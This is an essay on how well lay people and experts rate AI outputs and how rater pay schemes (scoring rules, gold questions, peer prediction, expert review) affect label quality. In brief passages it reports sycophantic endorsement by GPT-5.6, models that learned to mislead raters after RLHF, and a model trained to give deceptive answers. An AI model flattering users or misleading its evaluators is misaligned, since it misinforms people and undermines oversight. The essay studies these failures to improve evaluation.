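Most raters judge ordinary answers rather than exam questions. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared how doctors and the public judged medical advice. *NEJM AI* published it in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, with "maybe" as an option, and the researchers classed 44% of the AI answers as low in accuracy.

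In one of the experiments, 96 lay people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them, and said whether each was valid.

| Answer | Share of lay judgements that called it valid |
|---|---|
| AI answer, high accuracy | 95% |
| AI answer, low accuracy | 87% |
| Doctor's answer | 81% |

Lay people called 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers invalid, and 5% of the high-accuracy ones. Counting "invalid" as a flag gives a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of about 1.4. The lay people may have been slightly able to tell better answers from worse ones, but they accepted the large majority of both.

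The physicians' labels are also imperfect. An answer counted as low in accuracy if most of the physicians chose "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers may have been doubtful rather than false. Knowing that an AI had written the answers may also have made the physicians harsher. Three of the original four also rated the doctors' answers, knowing which were which, and gave the AI's answers significantly lower marks for accuracy. Six other physicians who didn't know the source rated the two kinds about equally. Because the two groups were different people, knowing the source may not explain the whole difference. Still, some of the public's apparent mistakes could be errors in the physicians' labels.

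GPT-3 is also several generations old. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan et al., 2026) tested a much newer model, GPT-5.6, for a subtler fault by having it reply to Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice. Some replies endorsed the poster's account of events, for example by agreeing that a friend had meant to be cruel. Such an endorsement isn't necessarily false, but the model has only one side of the story, and agreeing too readily is a form of sycophancy.

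Two annotators from a university counselling programme independently coded 60 of the replies. The researchers also recruited 94 American adults as lay raters, about three per reply, and checked whether the majority of lay raters noticed what both trained annotators had marked. Besides endorsement, the researchers looked for soothing (comforting the writer) and reframing (offering another way to see the situation).

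| Behaviour in the reply | Lay hit rate | Lay false-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 41% | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| Reframing | 67% | 20% | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Endorsement | 60% | 14% | 1.3 | 0.4 |

Chi and colleagues stress that lay raters missed 40% of the endorsements. But d′ and c, calculated here from the published rates, suggest that lay majorities could detect endorsement about as well as the other two behaviours, and missed more of it because they needed more evidence before marking it. If so, telling lay raters to mark even mild agreement might recover many of the missed cases but also produce more false alarms. The hit rate for endorsement is based on only 30 instances, so the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

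Individual lay raters were far less reliable than the majorities. Their consistency, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.29 for soothing and 0.08 for endorsement. The trained annotators also agreed less on endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40 compared with 0.80 for soothing (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The comparison used only cases where both annotators agreed, which probably left out the hardest ones.

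Asking lay people which reply they preferred would not have revealed the problem. When Chi and colleagues told the model to act as a close friend, it endorsed more and reframed less than when they told it to act as a therapist. Lay raters scored the friend's replies 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78, a difference too small to matter. Training a model on such ratings would not discourage endorsement.

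### When experts disagree

Developers often treat an expert's label as the correct answer, which is risky if another expert would have chosen differently. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) measured how often physicians disagreed when judging AI answers to health questions. The dataset contains 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians about whether an answer met a particular criterion, usually with two physicians per case. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

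That is more disagreement than it sounds, because the physicians said the criterion was met 77% of the time, and two people who said so at random that often would disagree in only about 35% of cases. This implies that the physicians' kappa was a little under 0.4, similar to the counselling annotators' kappa for endorsement.

Most of the disagreement among the physicians was specific to the case. They tended to agree about very good and very bad answers but split on borderline ones, though this pattern is partly built into the method because Borgohain and Mariathas measured an answer's quality by the same votes. Differences in how lenient the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians hardly changed the rate of disagreement. No medical specialty was clearly more contentious than the others.

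Missing information had a clearer effect. When a question was ambiguous or left out relevant context, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high as when nothing was uncertain. The odds didn't rise when the medical evidence itself was uncertain. A developer might therefore get more consistent labels by supplying the patient's age or medication than by hiring more eminent doctors. The improvement would probably be small, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

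Lawyers can agree closely when they judge an answer one issue at a time. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers used a list of the issues each AI answer should have covered. Their agreement was 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa on which researchers usually look for at least 0.67. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts with only brief instructions gave 50 exam answers marks out of ten, and their marks had an average correlation of 0.70. The measures and tasks differ, so comparing these results isn't a fair test of whether issue lists improve agreement. Detailed criteria don't guarantee agreement, since HealthBench's physicians also had specific criteria and still disagreed.

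AI judges are a cheaper alternative to experts, but the legal results are mixed. *LEXam* also compared the combined mark of several AI judges with each expert's mark in turn. The AI mark was closer than the expert's to the average of the other two experts' marks on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers. This comparison gave the AI judges an advantage, because combining marks removes some random error, while each expert marked alone.

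In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), an official Polish examining committee and GPT-4o marked the same AI-written answers to a professional law exam. GPT-4o marked every answer higher than the committee did and hardly distinguished the good answers from the bad. Its assessments of style broadly matched the committee's, but it missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses the committee found. The AI judges in the study of issue lists were also more lenient than the lawyers, and sometimes confused similar legal concepts.

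Subject knowledge should help a rater catch some mistakes. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a researcher testing an AI system noticed that it had failed to recognise two states as mutually exclusive, an error that someone outside the field would have missed. Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers also had trouble spotting figures that broke a reporting rule they didn't know. However, none of the legal studies included lay raters, so they can't show how many more errors a lawyer would catch than a lay rater.

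### Many lay raters instead of one expert

A developer who can't afford experts can ask several lay people about each output and average their answers. The best-known evidence for this comes from a study of news, *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), which used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for fact-checking. Professional fact-checkers researched the articles, while lay people read only the headlines and opening sentences. The average rating from a small group of lay people, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, matched the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings matched one another.

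That is an impressive result for people who did no research, but the standard is easier to reach than it sounds. It compares agreement between two averages with agreement between pairs of individuals, and an average contains less random error than a single rating. Chi and colleagues found a similar result. On endorsement, agreement between the lay average and the trained annotators' average was 0.41, slightly above the 0.40 between the two annotators, even though individual lay raters were barely consistent with each other.

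Averaging works because it cancels some errors and not others. Write rater i's score for an output as

score = truth + b + eᵢ

where b is an error that all the raters share and eᵢ is that rater's own error. If the individual errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, their average shrinks as the group grows. With 16 raters, it is typically a quarter of the size of one rater's error. The shared error b is exactly as large with 16 raters, or 16,000, as with one.

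A majority vote can be more or less accurate than a single rater. If 11 raters are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority will be right 92% of the time. But if an output repeats a popular misconception that only 40% of people recognize as false, the majority of 11 will be right about 25% of the time.

The political balance of the groups mattered because Democrats and Republicans tend to err in opposite directions about political news, so their errors partly cancel when the two are mixed. A developer can do the same only after identifying the error that its raters share and finding people who don't share it. Balancing lay raters by party would not help them with a question about drug interactions, for example.

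AI answers may lead raters to make the same errors because they are written to seem complete and fluent. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes three rounds in which people evaluated chatbot answers. They tended to treat dense information and many references as signs of quality, even when the references weren't credible or relevant, and they missed factual errors. If most raters are impressed by references, adding more raters will make the average rating more precise but won't correct this shared bias.

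Crowds can also be unreliable in the ordinary sense. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowdworkers classified 20 texts, half of them easy for language models to agree on and half difficult. Their labels agreed less closely with those of the other human annotators than the models' labels did. That need not contradict Allen and colleagues, since individually unreliable people can still produce a good average, but the group may have to be large. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of n raters as

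nr / [1 + (n − 1)r]

where r is the reliability of one rater. For Chi and colleagues' ratings of soothing, with r at 0.29, about ten lay raters would bring the reliability of the average to 0.8. For endorsement, with r at 0.08, it would take about 46. Even then, the result would be a dependable measure of what lay people think endorsement is, which may not be what a clinician means by it.

### People who know how chatbots write

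Experience with AI text can make people better at recognizing it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer asked people to judge whether 300 articles were written by a person or an AI. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one. In an experiment by Shekar and colleagues, 98 lay people tried to tell GPT-3's medical answers from doctors' answers and were right between 50% and 53% of the time, no better than guessing. Those answers averaged fewer than 50 words, so readers had much less text to judge than in a whole article.

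Recognising that an AI wrote something doesn't show whether it is true. In a typical rating job, an AI wrote every output, so a rater who could identify AI text perfectly would identify the true and false outputs alike as AI-written. Their d′ for authorship could be very high while their d′ for falsehood was zero. The skill could make their labels worse if they treat signs of AI writing as signs of error, as the physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study may have done when they knew the source. That would raise their false alarms on any model that is usually right.

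Knowing one system's mistakes is more promising. In 21 experimental comparisons analyzed by Bond and DePaulo, judges who had seen a speaker before were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for judges who hadn't. A rater who has checked hundreds of answers from one chatbot might learn that it invents page numbers or misreads tables, and Jain and colleagues' raters seemed to improve with practice. But raters would still need feedback, and a new version of the chatbot might make different mistakes.

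## How should raters be paid when the right answer is uncertain?

Even expert raters are often unsure about an output. Developers need to know which labels are doubtful so they can have those outputs checked again, but a bonus for each correct label gives raters no reason to say when they are unsure. Paying raters to report their uncertainty honestly is easiest when the developer already knows the right answer.

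### Paying for honest confidence

Wen and colleagues, whose models became better at misleading raters after RLHF, asked raters how likely each output was to be correct, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. When the output was a computer program, pay depended on both the label and the rater's confidence in it.

| Rater's confidence in the label | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
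| Certain | $9 | $1 |
| 75% sure | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

A rater who is right with probability p expects 1 + 8p dollars from claiming certainty and 2 + 2p dollars from claiming to be 75% sure. Claiming certainty pays better whenever p is above 1/6. Raters can always choose the label that seems more likely, so p should be at least 1/2, and claiming certainty always pays best. A rater who picks a label by coin toss and claims certainty earns $5 on average, compared with $2 for admitting they have no idea.

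Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their payment schedule for programs isn't a proper scoring rule, which would pay raters the most on average for reporting their true confidence. They wanted to discourage raters from answering 50%, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence figures as true probabilities. The raters don't seem to have exploited the schedule fully, because they claimed to be only 75% sure about most of the bad programs they newly approved after RLHF. For the passages, a correct label earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50 whatever the rater's confidence, so raters had no financial reason to report their confidence accurately.

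A quadratic rule removes the reward for exaggeration. If q is the confidence that the rater reports, one such rule pays

9[1 − (1 − q)²] dollars if the label is right

9[1 − q²] dollars if the label is wrong

A rater who is 70% sure and reports 70% gets $8.19 if right and $4.59 if wrong, which averages $7.11. Reporting 100% would pay $9 if right and nothing if wrong, an average of $6.30. In general, a rater whose actual confidence is p but who reports q loses 9(p − q)² dollars on average, so raters can expect to earn the most by reporting their actual confidence.

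But this rule gives raters less reason to be careful. On average, a coin-tosser who admits to being unsure earns $6.75 per program and a careful rater who is right 90% of the time earns $8.19, so being careful earns an extra $1.44. Under Wen and colleagues' schedule, the same two raters would average $5 and $8.20 by claiming certainty, a difference of $3.20. A developer could match those averages by replacing the 9 in the quadratic rule with 20 and subtracting $10 from every payment, but a rater who was certain and wrong would then owe the developer $10, which few raters would accept. A developer who can't charge for mistakes must either accept a weaker incentive for care or pay everyone more.

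Proper scoring rules also assume that raters care only about their average earnings. Someone who dislikes risk will report a confidence closer to 50% to avoid the worst outcome. Developers can avoid this by paying in lottery tickets for a single fixed prize, since a rater who can only win or lose does best by maximising the chance of winning. They should also tell raters that honest reports earn the most, because few people will work it out from the formula.

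### How pay changes what raters flag

Many labelling jobs ask only for a flag or a pass, and then the payments affect the rater's criterion, the amount of evidence needed before flagging. On a false output, the rater's stake is the pay for flagging it minus the pay for passing it. On a true output, it is the pay for passing minus the pay for flagging. A rater who wants the most money should flag an output whenever

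chance it is false × stakes on false items > chance it is true × stakes on true items

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often false outputs give this impression than true ones do. Multiplying it by base rate/(1 − base rate) gives the odds that the output is false. The rater should therefore flag when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − base rate)/base rate] × [stakes on true items/stakes on false items]

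If 10% of outputs are false and the stakes are equal, the threshold is 9. Suppose raters apply this threshold to 1,000 outputs, 100 of them false, and their impressions follow the bell curves of signal detection theory.

| Stakes | d′ | False outputs flagged (of 100) | True outputs flagged (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Equal | 2 | 46 | 16 |
| Nine times higher on false items | 1 | 69 | 278 |
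| Nine times higher on false items | 2 | 84 | 143 |

With equal stakes, a rater with a d′ of 1 earns the most by letting 96 of the 100 falsehoods through. The labels would be 90% accurate but almost useless for catching errors. A developer who loses nine times as much from a missed falsehood as from a false alarm should set the stakes in the same ratio, even though raters will then flag hundreds of true outputs.

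Real raters don't calculate likelihood ratios, and they often don't know the base rate. With feedback, they may still drift towards the threshold that pays better, or the developer can tell them how sure they should be before flagging. If the stakes are equal, they should flag anything more likely false than true. If the stakes are nine times higher on false items, they should flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being false.

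### Paying on gold questions

Developers know the answers to only a small share of the items they send out, so they often base the bonus on these "gold questions", which are mixed in with the rest. Raters who can't tell which items are gold should use the base rate among the gold questions, since no other items affect their pay. If half of the gold questions are false, the threshold for labeling an item false falls from 9 to 1 under equal stakes. Making the stakes nine times higher on false items would have the same effect. A developer can therefore make raters more suspicious by including more false gold questions, perhaps without intending to.

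In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues analyse such bonuses with a principal-agent model, the standard economic account of hiring someone whose effort the employer can't observe. The company announces a payment scheme, and the rater then decides how carefully to work. The rater gains the value of the pay minus the burden of the effort, and the company gains the value of careful labels minus the pay. The scheme must leave the rater at least as well off as turning the job down, and the company must assume that the rater will choose the level of care that maximises the rater's own gain.

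Suppose a rater gets a bonus for answering at least eight of ten gold questions correctly. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance of earning it, and one who is right 60% of the time has a 17% chance. If taking care raises a rater's accuracy from 60% to 90%, it raises the chance of a bonus by 76 percentage points. For care to be worthwhile, the bonus must then exceed about 1.3 times the money that would compensate the rater for the extra effort on the whole batch, not just the ten gold questions.

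The same bonus gives a rater who lacks knowledge much less reason to take care. If care improves accuracy only from 60% to 65%, the chance of a bonus rises from 17% to 26%, and the bonus would have to be almost 11 times the cost of care to make care worthwhile.

More gold questions make the test fairer but don't stop raters from easing off. With 100 gold questions and a pass mark of 80, a rater who is right 90% of the time is almost certain to pass. A rater who relaxes to 85% still passes about 93% of the time, so the extra five points of accuracy earn very little. Liu and colleagues show that this is a general problem with all-or-nothing bonuses. As the number of checked items n grows, the gap between the company's outcome and the one it could reach by observing care directly shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). If pay instead rises steadily with the share of checked items the rater gets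 right, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the gap to about 44% of its original size with a bonus and to 25% with steadily rising pay. These rates hold for large numbers of checks, so they don't show which scheme is better when there are only ten.

Using experts to check ordinary labels can be very expensive. Liu and colleagues calculate that on three of four preference datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checks to distinguish careful raters from less careful ones. If each rater produced 1,000 labels a week, experts would have to redo several hundred of them, and the company might as well hire the experts to do the labelling. The fourth dataset needed far fewer checks because most of its comparisons had a clear winner. Labels about plain facts should also need fewer checks.

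Liu and colleagues' cheaper alternative is to show raters some items twice and check whether they give the same label. This works well in their model, where careless raters label at random. But a careless rater who approves everything would also be perfectly consistent, as would a careful rater who believes the same falsehood both times. When raters judge truth, a consistency check can therefore detect random labeling but can't establish that the labels are accurate.

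### Choosing the gold questions

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, some of the same researchers (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) set two criteria for choosing gold questions. The answer must be certain, because a wrong answer to a disputed question doesn't show carelessness. The question must also look like the ordinary items, or raters will save their effort for the gold ones. They recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, because raters can find ways around a small set.

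They find candidates with a reward model, which predicts the answers people will prefer. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time on the 10% of items where it was most confident. They suggest that experts then check the selection. This is a convenient way to find clear questions, but it is likely to leave out persuasive falsehoods, because a model trained to predict people's choices will probably favor an answer that fools most of them. A developer who cares about such falsehoods has to plant some deliberately, with answers that experts have established by other means.

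Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their questions on 90 people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for online studies. Each person picked the safer AI response in each of nine pairs. Two pairs were gold questions, and answering both correctly earned a bonus worth half the base pay. Half of the participants saw ordinary-looking gold questions. The others saw the same questions with an added line that told them which response to select.

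| Gold questions | Accuracy on other items, if both gold answers were right | Accuracy on other items, if not |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good raters from weaker ones by 11 points, and the instructed questions separated them by seven. With 45 people in each half and only seven other items per person, the difference between those gaps could easily be due to chance. One instructed question was also flawed because it told people to select a response that explained how to hurt a former partner on social media, so someone who sensibly picked the safer response would have failed. Because everyone could earn the bonus, the experiment shows how well gold questions sort raters but doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more accurate.

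### Paying raters to agree

When nobody knows the right answer, a developer can compare raters' labels instead. In the simplest scheme, the developer pays a rater for giving the same label as another rater chosen at random. This assumes that a rater who thinks an output is false also expects others to think so, which is usually reasonable for obvious errors.

The assumption fails for a persuasive falsehood. If it fools 70% of raters, a rater who sees through it will match a random peer only 30% of the time by flagging it, compared with 70% by passing it. Raters who don't realise they are in the minority may still flag it, but they lose money by doing so and could learn from their pay to stop. The scheme is therefore most likely to suppress correct labels on the outputs that mislead the most people.

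Paying for agreement also rewards raters who put in no effort. If everyone passes every output, everyone matches and collects the full payment. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, describe schemes that correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, estimated from the raters' labels on other items. Suppose careful raters pass 80% of outputs and agree with each other 85% of the time. Two people who passed 80% at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so careful raters earn 85 − 68 = 17 points per item. If everyone passes everything, actual and chance agreement are both 100%, so everyone earns nothing.

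Raters can defeat the correction by using a shared shortcut. Suppose they all flag the fifth of outputs that have no references and pass the rest. They agree 100% of the time, chance agreement is still 68%, and they earn 32 points per item, almost twice as much as the careful raters. Once most raters use the shortcut, anyone who stops will earn less, so they don't need to conspire to keep it going.

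Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme of this kind can rule the problem out if it relies only on raters' reports, without prior knowledge of how those reports are related. Their main example is students who grade one another's essays and can see the length and spelling mistakes at a glance. AI outputs offer similar shortcuts, such as fluency, length and the number of references.

A chatbot may be an even better shortcut for raters. According to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 34% of Prolific participants in a survey said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. Raters may use them less when they only have to click a label. But two raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree, and both may repeat errors that the chatbot shares with the model that wrote the output. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) adapts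 this sort of scoring to chatbot use, on the assumption that the developer has samples of the low-effort information that raters might be using. A developer can easily collect a chatbot's labels, but not a sample of every other shortcut.

### Peer prediction and Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction pays raters for labels that help to predict other people's labels, even when the labels don't match. In the original version, the developer uses one rater's label to forecast another's, and pays the first rater according to how good the forecast was. Suppose raters flag 20% of outputs overall. When one rater flags an output, the chance that another will flag it is 60%, and when one passes it, the chance is 10%. The payment is

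$1 × [1 − (result − forecast)²]

where the result is 1 if the other rater flags the output and 0 otherwise. A rater who finds an ordinary output false expects the other to flag it with a probability of 60%. Flagging it earns 76 cents on average, and passing it earns 51 cents, so honesty pays.

In this example, peer prediction pays more for flagging whenever the rater expects more than 35% of others to flag the output, compared with 50% under simple agreement pay. A rater who sees through a falsehood that fools 60% of people therefore earns more by flagging it. If the falsehood fools 70%, flagging earns 70 cents and passing earns 75.

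The original scheme requires the developer to know these percentages in advance and the raters to share the same expectations. Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, works without the developer knowing them. Raters give their own label and also predict what share of other raters will give each label. They earn money for accurate predictions and for choosing a label that is more common than the raters predicted.

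Paying a bonus for answers that are more common than raters predicted can reward a rater who sees through a persuasive falsehood, even when most raters believe it. Suppose 70% of raters believe the falsehood and expect only 10% to flag it, while the other 30% flag it and expect 30% to do so. The average prediction is that 16% will flag the output, but 30% do, so flagging earns the bonus. Passing the output is less common than predicted (70% against 84%), so it earns less.

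The same payments would also reward a minority that was wrong. If 30% of raters flag a true statement because they misread it, and the others expect only 10% to do so, the mistaken raters get the same bonus. The scheme assumes that raters share the same beliefs and reason correctly, differing only in what they have noticed. This is unlikely to hold when they rate politically charged outputs. Prelec's guarantee also requires an infinitely large group. Later versions work with as few as three raters, but they are still vulnerable to raters all using the same shortcut.

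Gao and colleagues describe the experimental evidence as mixed. They list three studies in which people reported truthfully under such schemes, including Shaw and colleagues' comparison of incentives for crowdworkers. In a fourth study they list, people coordinated on uninformative answers.

Another difficulty is that honesty maximises only a rater's average score. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that this is enough only if each extra point is worth the same to the rater. If the developer instead pays a bonus to everyone above a pass mark, or to the top 10%, a rater near the line may gain from a riskier strategy. Zhang and colleagues propose a scheme for two-way labels that gives an honest rater at least as good a chance as a dishonest one of reaching any given score. A developer could then attach any bonus to the scores without giving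 a rater a reason to be dishonest, provided the other raters are honest too.

### Peer prediction with language models

The most relevant recent test used AI systems in place of paid raters. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, had several language models answer the same questions. Another model, which they call the expert, estimated how likely one model's answer was before and after seeing a second model's answer. The second model scored

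log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer)

so answers that made other answers easier to predict scored highly. The scoring didn't use the correct answers.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers that scored higher under peer prediction. This restored most of the accuracy the model had lost, even though the expert used for scoring was about 60 times smaller than the model. Retraining worked less well when an AI judge rated the answers directly, even when the judge was about 50 times larger than the expert. In another test, direct judges did worse than guessing at spotting deceptive models five to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

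These results are encouraging, but the set-up favoured honesty. Only one of the four models whose answers produced the training scores was told to deceive, so a truthful answer was usually used to predict other truthful answers. When a falsehood fools 70% of raters, most of the other answers are false instead. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems cover a single deceptive participant, not a colluding group. Raters who make the same mistake could cause the same problem without colluding.

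The method may also transfer poorly to human labels. A full written answer contains a lot of information that helps predict another answer, while a label of "true" or "false" contains very little. The models were trained on their scores, whereas paid raters have to understand a scheme, or at least trust it, before it can change their behaviour. No published experiment seems to have tested peer prediction or Bayesian truth serum on people paid to judge whether AI outputs are true.

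### Paying later, after expert review

Gao and colleagues favour a simpler scheme. The developer sends a random sample of labelled items to a trusted expert, pays a bonus when the rater's label matches the expert's, and pays a flat rate for everything else. Raters then have no reason to guess what their peers think. If experts are right about a persuasive falsehood 90% of the time, a rater who flags it will match the expert 90% of the time, compared with 30% for a peer.

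Paying raters for agreeing with each other on items that experts don't check can do harm. Suppose the developer pays £1 for matching an expert's label, careful labels are right 90% of the time, and a shortcut shared by raters is right 60% of the time. Care costs the rater 5 pence per item. With flat pay on unchecked items, care is worthwhile if experts check more than 17% of items. If the developer instead pays £1 for matching a peer on those items, and the peers use the shortcut, a careful rater will match them only about 58% of the time. Experts would then have to check about 65% of items to make care worthwhile. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that flat pay on unchecked items needs fewer expert checks than any suitable form of peer prediction they know of.

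With a larger bonus, experts can check fewer items. At £5 per match, they need to check only a little over 3%. If each review costs £3, this cuts the cost of expert time from 50 pence per label to 10 pence. Careful raters still receive about 15 pence in bonuses per label on average, but in fewer, larger payments. Someone who labels 300 items a week would get about nine £5 bonuses, which is probably steady enough for most people. Someone who does a single batch of 20 would usually get nothing.

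The developer must randomly choose which items experts check. Sending experts only the outputs that raters disagree on would save money, but then nobody would check a falsehood that every rater had passed. Raters could also avoid checks by choosing the label they expect most other raters to choose.

When pay depends on a later expert review, raters have to trust that the review will happen and that the developer will pay, and some will have left before the results arrive. They also learn less from late feedback. Gold questions avoid these problems because the developer can mark them immediately. It therefore makes sense to use them for training and for catching careless work, and to save expert review for errors that gold questions don't cover yet.

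Expert review fails if the expert makes the same mistake as the raters. If a falsehood fools 60% of experts, a rater who sees through it will match the expert only 40% of the time, so the rater is better off passing it, just as under agreement pay. Even without deception, experts can often disagree, as the physicians in Borgohain and Mariathas did. Reviewers should therefore have more time and better sources than the raters had, and should not see the raters' labels before deciding.

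A developer with few experts could arrange raters in layers. Gao and colleagues describe a proposal by de Alfaro and others in which experts check the top layer, and each layer serves as the standard for the one below. This needs far fewer expert reviews, but the raters below will earn money for copying any mistake the top layer shares.

Gao and colleagues report that the simpler scheme worked well over three years in a large university class, where teaching assistants checked some of the grades students gave each other. Teaching assistants can usually recognise a good essay, but an expert reviewing AI outputs may face text that training has made persuasive. How well the scheme works for people rating AI outputs will depend mainly on how often the experts are fooled too. A developer can estimate this by planting known falsehoods among the items the experts review.
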